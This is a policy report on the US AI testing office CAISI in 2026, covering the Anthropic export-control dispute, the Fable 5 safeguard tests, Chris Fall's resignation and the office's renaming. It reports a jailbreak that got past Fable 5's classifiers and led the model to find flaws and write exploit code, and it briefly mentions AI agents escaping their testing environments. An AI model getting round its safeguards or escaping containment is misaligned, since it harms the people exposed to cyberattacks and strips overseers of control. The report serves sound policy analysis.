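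The report relied on unnamed sources, but the White House did not deny it. Spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

CAISI's publications neither confirm nor rule out a pause. NIST's list of CAISI items shows no model evaluations between those of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May and GLM-5.2 on 17 July, but CAISI had gone longer without publishing one before May.

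The GLM-5.2 assessment, which CAISI published before the order's August deadline for the framework, included cyberattack scores for American models, among them Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Any pause was therefore limited, and if the instruction was still in force, it did not keep American results out of reports on Chinese models.

In August, Khanna raised a different omission, citing reports that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on content manipulation by Chinese models. CAISI had already left the subject out of its DeepSeek evaluation in May, so the June instruction cannot have been the original cause.

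### The export controls on Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, the same day as the Journal's report. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for cyber defense.

On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models. Lutnick signed the letter, according to Axios. Anthropic had to block all foreign nationals from using the models, both abroad and in the United States. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the ban included the company's own foreign employees. US export law can treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, which would explain why the controls covered people in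 the United States.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so the company shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, gives the legal concern as "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to US national security. That phrase comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios reported that Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department did not oversee AI testing.

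Anthropic disputed the danger. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and every model tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration code. If those results are right, the Amazon report did not show that Fable 5 gave attackers anything new.

*AISN #75*, the newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argued that the government's case was stronger. Anthropic itself had decided that Mythos 5 was too dangerous to release to the public. Fable 5 was the same model with more safeguards, so its safety depended on those safeguards working. Anthropic's comparison shows that one reported bypass was minor, but it cannot rule out a worse one. The company acknowledged that probably no developer could make a model's safeguards unbreakable.

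The controls did not formally contradict the executive order issued ten days earlier. The order says only that its own section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing. It leaves intact agencies' other legal powers, one of which the Commerce Department used to impose the controls.

The department acted three days after the models' release, using a power that belonged to the Bureau of Industry and Security. None of the accounts of the decision mentions advice from CAISI, though it may have advised Lutnick privately. The only outside technical evidence that Anthropic or the press described came from Amazon.

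### CAISI's tests of Fable 5's safeguards

Over the next two and a half weeks, Anthropic worked with the government to get the controls lifted. Fall met with Anthropic and administration officials during this dispute.

The discussions centered on Fable 5's classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests to the main model, and its answers, for signs of a harmful cyber task and block the response if they detect one. Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones, so Anthropic set Fable 5's to block many requests that were probably harmless. With this safety margin, someone who gets slightly past the classifiers is still unlikely to reach anything dangerous. Anthropic argued that the Amazon researchers had only got responses that fell within this margin.

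Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 would pass the blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. The new classifier also raised more false alarms when people used the model for ordinary programming.

Anthropic wrote on 30 June that CAISI researchers had tested "both our prior and new safeguards" and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The statement is the most direct evidence that CAISI contributed to how the government handled the dispute.

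CAISI does not appear to have published the results, so the wording is Anthropic's. The company did not say how many attempts the researchers made, what kinds of attack they used or how long they had. "Extraordinarily strong" is also much vaguer than CAISI's usual findings. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, for example, CAISI described the requests it had used and how often the model refused them.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to present the result favorably, but it is unlikely to have invented the finding, because it published the statement on the day the controls ended, when misrepresenting one of the Commerce Department's own offices would have been a serious risk. Lutnick also wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. CAISI was the obvious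 office in the department to do that analysis.

CAISI's favorable verdict on the old safeguards is harder to fit with the government's actions. Anthropic does not say when CAISI tested them. If it was before 12 June, the department restricted Fable 5 despite a good result from its own experts, and if it was afterward, the department acted before it had their opinion. The verdict and the controls could both have been reasonable, since safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap that worries officials.

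No public account shows whether Fall directed the tests or discussed the results with Lutnick. His lack of ties to Anthropic would have been useful, since Burns would probably have had to stay out of the work.

### How the models came back

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organizations, fewer than originally had access, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported. On 30 June Lutnick ended the controls on both models in a letter to the company. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5.

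Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile" and said it undermined AI governance in other countries too. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute in New York, had described the original ban as chaotic.

Anthropic also promised to give "designated government partners" expanded early access to models with important new abilities in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It said it would assign technical staff to help the evaluators and provide computing power for government research. CAISI could have benefited, but Anthropic did not specify which agencies it meant.

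Companies and the government also lacked a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposed four questions:

1. How much does the jailbreak add to what an attacker could do with existing tools?
2. For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
3. How much skill and effort does an attacker need to use it?
4. How easily can someone find out about it?

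Writing such voluntary standards was part of CAISI's job. Here the companies started the work, although Anthropic said it also wanted to develop a shared standard with the government.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day the government allowed Mythos 5 to return in part, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to make the model widely available immediately, but began with a small group of partners at the government's request.

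OpenAI had told the government who the partners were, but its announcement did not say that officials had chosen them. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the political risk analysis company RANE, describes the partners as "vetted by the federal government". OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced the limited release as "bad news".

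Twelve days later, on 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government was thus influencing who got new models, and when, before it had finished the voluntary framework.

CAISI probably tested GPT-5.6, since it had an agreement with OpenAI and was still evaluating frontier models that summer. But there is no public evidence that it recommended the limited release or the wider one. OpenAI's safety report on the model listed weaknesses found by the British institute but none found by CAISI. The evidence of CAISI's involvement is much weaker than in the Fable 5 dispute, where Anthropic named it.

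### Gold Eagle

In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the executive order had called for. AI models were finding flaws faster than companies could fix them, and different organizations risked scanning the same software. Gold Eagle was to collect reports of flaws, coordinate the checks on them and decide which to fix first. It would then pass the information to the people defending the affected systems.

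The White House (2026) named the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security, CISA and the Department of War as the agencies involved. The announcement quoted three cabinet secretaries and Cairncross. It did not mention CAISI, NIST or the Commerce Department.

The omission is weak evidence that officials were ignoring CAISI, because the announcement followed the order, which had already left the Commerce Department out of the clearinghouse. Gold Eagle also dealt with the flaws themselves, whereas CAISI measured how well AI models could find and exploit them.

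NIST's absence is more surprising, because NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalog of known software flaws. The Next Web's *The White House's Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* noted that Gold Eagle overlaps with this database and with CISA's existing program for reporting flaws. The White House did not say which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day, and the announcement did not suggest that Gold Eagle could force a company to fix anything.

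### Who had influence over AI policy

Axios' account of the White House in mid-June helps explain why formal responsibility was so scattered. David Sacks had stepped back from daily work on AI, and another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was about to leave. Several officials with competing interests were filling the gap:

- **Howard Lutnick** had reportedly been out of favor earlier, but the export controls made him a central figure.
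- **Scott Bessent** had the trust of banks and infrastructure companies, and was more sympathetic to Anthropic than Secretary of War Pete Hegseth was.
- **Susie Wiles**, the chief of staff, had listened to Bessent's concerns about Mythos and helped reopen contact with Anthropic.
- **Ryan Baasch**, of the National Economic Council, continued Sacks's and Krishnan's work, including their campaign to override state AI laws.

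Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was moving too slowly. The White House denied any conflict and said the two men were working closely together. Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind, was also planning to leave, which would further reduce the administration's technical expertise.

This account mentions Fall only in Lutnick's entry, in a sentence about Fall's technical meetings. Lutnick's new importance could have helped CAISI, because he oversaw it and needed technical advice. But his influence came from his power to impose export controls, which he could use without CAISI's support.

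### Did the government create a licensing system?

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August, after Fall had left, and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was expected to contain rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property. Fortune reported that companies accepted it at a White House meeting, but the public did not learn which models it covered or which organizations were trusted partners.

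Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that the framework was voluntary "in name only". He wrote that no single step had created a licensing system, but that the steps together amounted to one. The government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two weeks later OpenAI accepted a request to limit GPT-5.6, knowing what had happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation has different politics, but its *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise argued on 26 June that the order had really created an involuntary system of approval.

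Conner accepted that the action against Anthropic's models might have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He objected mainly that the president could use such a power secretly and unfairly. For example, the government could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. He wanted Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, with public disclosure and court review.

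"Licensing" describes OpenAI's case well, since the company waited for the government's agreement before a broad launch. It fits Anthropic's case less well, because Anthropic released Fable 5 without needing a license and the government intervened afterward. Still, Fable 5's return looks much like a licensing decision, since Lutnick said his department had worked to "approve" the model.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October follow-up article for the national security law site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked whether the secret framework prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. CAISI tested models jointly with the British institute, and if companies could no longer give the institute early access, CAISI might lose its most experienced partner for testing unreleased models.

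### Was CAISI bypassed?

Transformer argued in July that the administration had been able to sideline CAISI, citing the removal of Burns, the deleted May announcement and the halt to publishing. The executive order strengthens this argument, because officials designing a national system for testing frontier models gave the lead to agencies other than CAISI, which already had agreements with the companies. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials thought the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

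SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* instead called CAISI a "crucial hub" for assessing AI threats and said that the White House had emphasized its role. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the executive order, which never names CAISI. The article also says that CAISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic began early in the Trump administration, although both companies signed agreements under President Biden.

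The Fable 5 dispute is the better argument for CAISI's importance. The government needed to know whether the model's safeguards worked, and CAISI's researchers tested them before Lutnick lifted the controls. This is consistent with CAISI supplying technical evidence while more senior officials made the decisions. But it is only one case, and most of what is known about it comes from the company that benefited.

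The two views are partly compatible. The administration bypassed CAISI when it assigned authority over testing, but it still used CAISI's expertise in at least one urgent dispute, and the office continued to test models. Whether its results changed any decision is unknown. Lutnick might have lifted the controls anyway under pressure from Anthropic's customers or other officials.

Giving the NSA the lead on cyber tests was also defensible. The agency knows more than CAISI about real cyberattacks and can compare a model's abilities with classified information. Budd, who wanted CAISI to keep publishing, praised the NSA's expertise and asked the administration to let the two work together.

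## Fall's resignation and what followed

### The announcement of 20 July

News of Fall's resignation broke on Monday 20 July 2026, about three months after the Commerce Department chose him. Axios and the Daily Signal both presented the story as a scoop. Johnson's CyberScoop article, *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, credited Axios with the first report. Mitchell cited two unnamed sources in the Daily Signal, while Commerce spokesperson Benno Kass confirmed the news to Axios.

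Another spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, then told Axios that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would continue to oversee CAISI and also become its acting director. The department gave the same sentence to the Daily Signal and CyberScoop. It mentions "Chris's departure" without explaining it or thanking Fall.

The department gave no reason to CNBC either, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). Quartz, citing Reuters, reported that a spokesperson for President Trump declined to comment. Fall does not appear to have explained his decision to any of these outlets, and they do not give his last day in office.

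### Was the appointment always temporary?

The closest thing to an official explanation came from an unnamed Commerce official, who told Axios that the department had always intended Fall's appointment to be temporary and that Raman had spent the previous several weeks reviewing candidates to replace him. According to PYMNTS, The Hill also reported that the job was meant to be temporary, but its source may have been the same official.

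The department had not described the job that way in April. It called Fall the "next Director", and its statement in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* did not mention a limited term. A temporary director can have the full title, but the department called Raman "Acting" director in July, and it could have used the same word for Fall in April if it had seen him as temporary.

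Axios called the departure "abrupt". It added the department's statement to its article after publication, so it may have chosen that word before hearing the official's explanation.

Raman's arrival is the best argument for the official's account. In April, NIST was still waiting for a Senate-confirmed director. It would have made sense to put an experienced manager in charge of CAISI until the new NIST director could choose a permanent head. Fall left less than three weeks after Raman took office, which fits such a plan.

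The search for candidates is weaker evidence. If Raman had been looking for several weeks, the department knew by about the beginning of July that it would need a new director, so the resignation was less sudden than it looked from outside the government. But the department would also have started a search if Fall had told it in June that he wanted to leave, or if his superiors had decided to replace him. And if the department had planned since April for a short appointment, it might have had a successor ready.

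The official also had a reason to play down the departure, because CAISI had lost another director, Collin Burns, in April. The department probably knew about Fall's exit some weeks ahead, but there is no proof that it intended a short appointment from the beginning.

Several kinds of evidence could settle the question:

- **Fall's appointment papers.** Federal personnel forms usually give an end date for a temporary appointment.
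- **Messages from April** between Fall and the department's leaders about how long he would stay.
- **Records of the search for a successor.** If the department approached candidates in May, before Raman was in office, the official's account would be much more convincing.
- **Fall's resignation letter**, or a public account from him.

None of the reports of Fall's resignation offers evidence that he left because CAISI was losing influence, though that would be an understandable reason. The executive order of 2 June had given the main testing duties to other agencies, and several of the reports mentioned that the White House had left CAISI out of Gold Eagle.

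### Arvind Raman takes over

Raman is a mechanical engineer who spent most of his career at Purdue University in Indiana. He joined the faculty as an assistant professor in 2000 and became dean of engineering in February 2023, according to NIST (2026). He has degrees from the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, Purdue and the University of California, Berkeley.

His research covered human biomechanics, electronics manufacturing and atomic force microscopy, which maps a surface by moving an extremely fine probe across it. He had often worked with NIST researchers on nanotechnology. This was good preparation for running a measurement agency, but NIST's biography mentions no work on testing AI models. Like Fall, he would have had to rely on CAISI's technical staff for that expertise.

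The Senate confirmed Raman on 18 May, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not swear him in until 30 June, the day Lutnick lifted the export controls on Anthropic's models. Raman was therefore not in office when the department imposed the controls or when the president signed the June executive order. NIST's announcement of his arrival discussed AI mainly as a tool for developing semiconductors, quantum computers, biotechnology and manufacturing, and did not mention CAISI.

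From 20 July Raman was both head of CAISI and director of NIST, the post to which CAISI's head reported. One advantage for the office was that its head had a formal part in the new system for the first time, because the June executive order had given an advisory role to NIST's director but none to Fall.

But Raman also had to run the rest of NIST, whose laboratories work on subjects from cybersecurity to manufacturing. CAISI no longer had a full-time director to recruit specialists, deal with AI companies and defend the office in disputes with other agencies.

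### Reactions to the departure

Most coverage treated the resignation as a sign of instability. Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns* (2026) called it the latest shakeup in the administration's plans for AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, wrote that it left the office without a permanent leader at a delicate moment for technology policy. Quartz linked it to the deletion of the May testing agreements from the government's website and treated both as part of a pattern of changing direction.

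MeriTalk counted Fall as the second CAISI director to resign within three months. That count includes Burns, who, according to the Daily Signal, had never finished joining the office.

According to PYMNTS, CNBC reported that Fall's exit left the White House with no clear lead on AI policy and research. That overstates his position, because he ran a testing office and more senior officials had been making the main decisions. The lack of a lead had more to do with David Sacks, who stepped down as White House AI adviser in March and had no successor.

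Reporters also disagreed about how much the office mattered. Johnson described CAISI as a key hub whose work the White House had elevated. NDTV's *US AI Safety Agency Head Chris Fall Resigns After Three Months* described it as sidelined from the administration's biggest AI decisions. NDTV's description fits the events of June and July better, although CAISI did test Anthropic's safeguards.

Fall's resignation was part of a wider turnover. In the Information article *Trump's AI Agenda Collides With Reality*, Schwartz blamed staff departures, turf battles and conflicting views for upsetting the administration's plans to avoid regulating AI.

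Changes of director did not stop CAISI's technical work. It published a joint test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 three days after the resignation, and another evaluation in September. The changes more likely harmed work that depends on a director's personal standing. Companies share unreleased models voluntarily, and they may be more cautious with an office whose leader and instructions could change within months. Specialists considering a job there would have had the same worry. The coverage gives no example of a company or an applicant withdrawing for this reason.

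### Hassabis's proposal for an industry body

Fall left while Washington was debating how to regulate the next generation of AI models. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms.

FINRA is a private nonprofit organization funded by the firms it supervises. It writes rules for these firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. It has power because federal law requires most firms that trade for the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules.

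A similar body for AI could solve some of CAISI's problems. It could pay technical experts more than the government does, and it would not lose its director because the White House changed its mind. If membership were compulsory, it could also require a developer to fix a dangerous model, which CAISI could not do.

That last advantage would probably depend on Congress. Without a law, membership would be voluntary, like CAISI's agreements, and a company could refuse to join, or could leave after a bad result. The body could also be reluctant to delay the products of the companies that fund it. FINRA has the same conflict of interest, which is one reason the government supervises it. An AI body would need a supervisor that understood frontier models well enough to notice when the tests were too easy.

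CAISI would still be necessary alongside such a body. The government would have to run the classified tests or closely control who did, and CAISI could also help the supervisor check the industry's results.

### No permanent successor by December

On 20 July the Commerce Department expected to announce a new director "in the coming weeks". More than four months later, it does not appear to have named one.

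Raman still led both NIST and CAISI on 4 September, according to *Movers and Shakers* (2026), a column from the American National Standards Institute. By then TIME had named him one of the 100 most influential people in AI. He was probably still acting director in early December, but no source from that month confirms it as clearly. CAISI's web pages do not name a director.

NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, which uses the office's new name, gives some idea of its condition at the end of September. It lists six teams:

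| Team | Main work |
|---|---|
| Agent Security | Hijacking, jailbreaks and other attacks on AI agents |
| Applied Systems | How people use AI in real work, and whether tests measure what they should |
| Chem/Bio | Chemical and biological abilities |
| Cyber | Ability to find and exploit software flaws |
| Frontier Assessment | General abilities of American and foreign models, including unreleased ones |
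| Partnerships | Agreements with companies and universities, guidelines and standards |

None of the six was hiring, even though the administration had asked Congress to fund 34 new AI posts at NIST in the fiscal year that began the next day. NIST gave no explanation, but the office may have been waiting for that money or for a permanent director. The Applied Systems team could still take on visiting researchers through a fellowship program run by the National Academies.

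### CAISI becomes CAISSI

The office changed its name again at the end of September 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), almost certainly because of an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) described the order's purpose as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that the order directed agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications.

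By 30 September, the day after the order, NIST's careers page for the office used the new name. NIST also updated its general page on AI that day, and a NIST page from 2017 now has the new term as its title, *Super intelligence*. ANSI was still using the name CAISI on 4 September.

Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. The order applies the term to AI in general, so the office's new name does not mean it now studies only superhuman systems. Trump defended the change on 4 December by saying, "It's not artificial, it's super." Two days later, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still using "AI".

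The renaming barely changed the office's duties. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists essentially the same tasks that Lutnick announced in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The office also kept its tasks from the AI Action Plan. The 2025 change from AISI to CAISI had mattered more because it came with new priorities.

Rep. Jay Obernolte's bill would change the name yet again if Congress passed it.

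The office has since issued work under its new name. One publication gives advice on preparing for and responding to incidents that occur while developers are training or testing a model. NIST is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much an AI system improves what a person can do. A typical study measures uplift as the difference in results between a group that does a task with the system and a similar group that does it without.

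Studies of this kind could fill a gap in the office's July assessment of GLM-5.2, which did not check whether the model's answers to biology questions were correct.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On Sunday 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other members are:

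- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce.

The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It is supposed to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no budget and no statutory authority.

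The Force and CAISSI are separate despite their similar names. CAISSI is a research office that tests models, and the Force is a group of four senior officials with no stated testing role. None of them comes from the Commerce Department, and there is no public sign that CAISSI reports to the Force.

The work of CAISI and the Force could still overlap, because Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's main contact for testing and the Force was now also responsible for dealing with AI companies. In May some White House officials had wanted a large testing center under the director of national intelligence, and Commerce officials had resisted. The Force did not create that center, but it gave Clayton, the intelligence director, a leading role in AI policy while CAISI had only an acting head.

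Ferguson's membership could also discourage organizations from sharing information with the government's testers. According to Stan, he had opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. All three had agreements with CAISSI and might fear that information they shared with the testers could reach an investigator. Obernolte's bill includes some protection against this.

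The announcement followed a White House meeting at which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed a voluntary safety accord. AP described the accord as a plan for the industry to police itself. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. The accord is one page long and sets no deadlines or penalties, so it is much weaker than oversight by a body like FINRA would be. It is also separate from CAISI's testing agreements, one of which is with Microsoft.

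### Fall's move to CSIS

In the autumn, Fall joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), where he had previously held an outside role. CSIS (2026) announced on 13 October that he was the new vice president of its Economic Security and Technology Department. It is unclear whether he had another job between CAISI and CSIS, or when CSIS first approached him. An offer before 20 July would help explain his resignation, but there is no evidence of one.

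The department's programs cover energy and climate, international business, China's economy, American innovation and strategic technologies. The department also includes the Wadhwani AI Center, so AI policy is part of Fall's new job. In some ways the job suits his broad career in research management better than CAISI did.

Fall could now speak more freely about how the government should test AI, including whether testing should be compulsory and which agency should lead it. He probably still could not discuss particular unreleased models, because CAISI had promised companies confidentiality. It is not clear whether he has published or said anything at CSIS about AI testing or his time in government.
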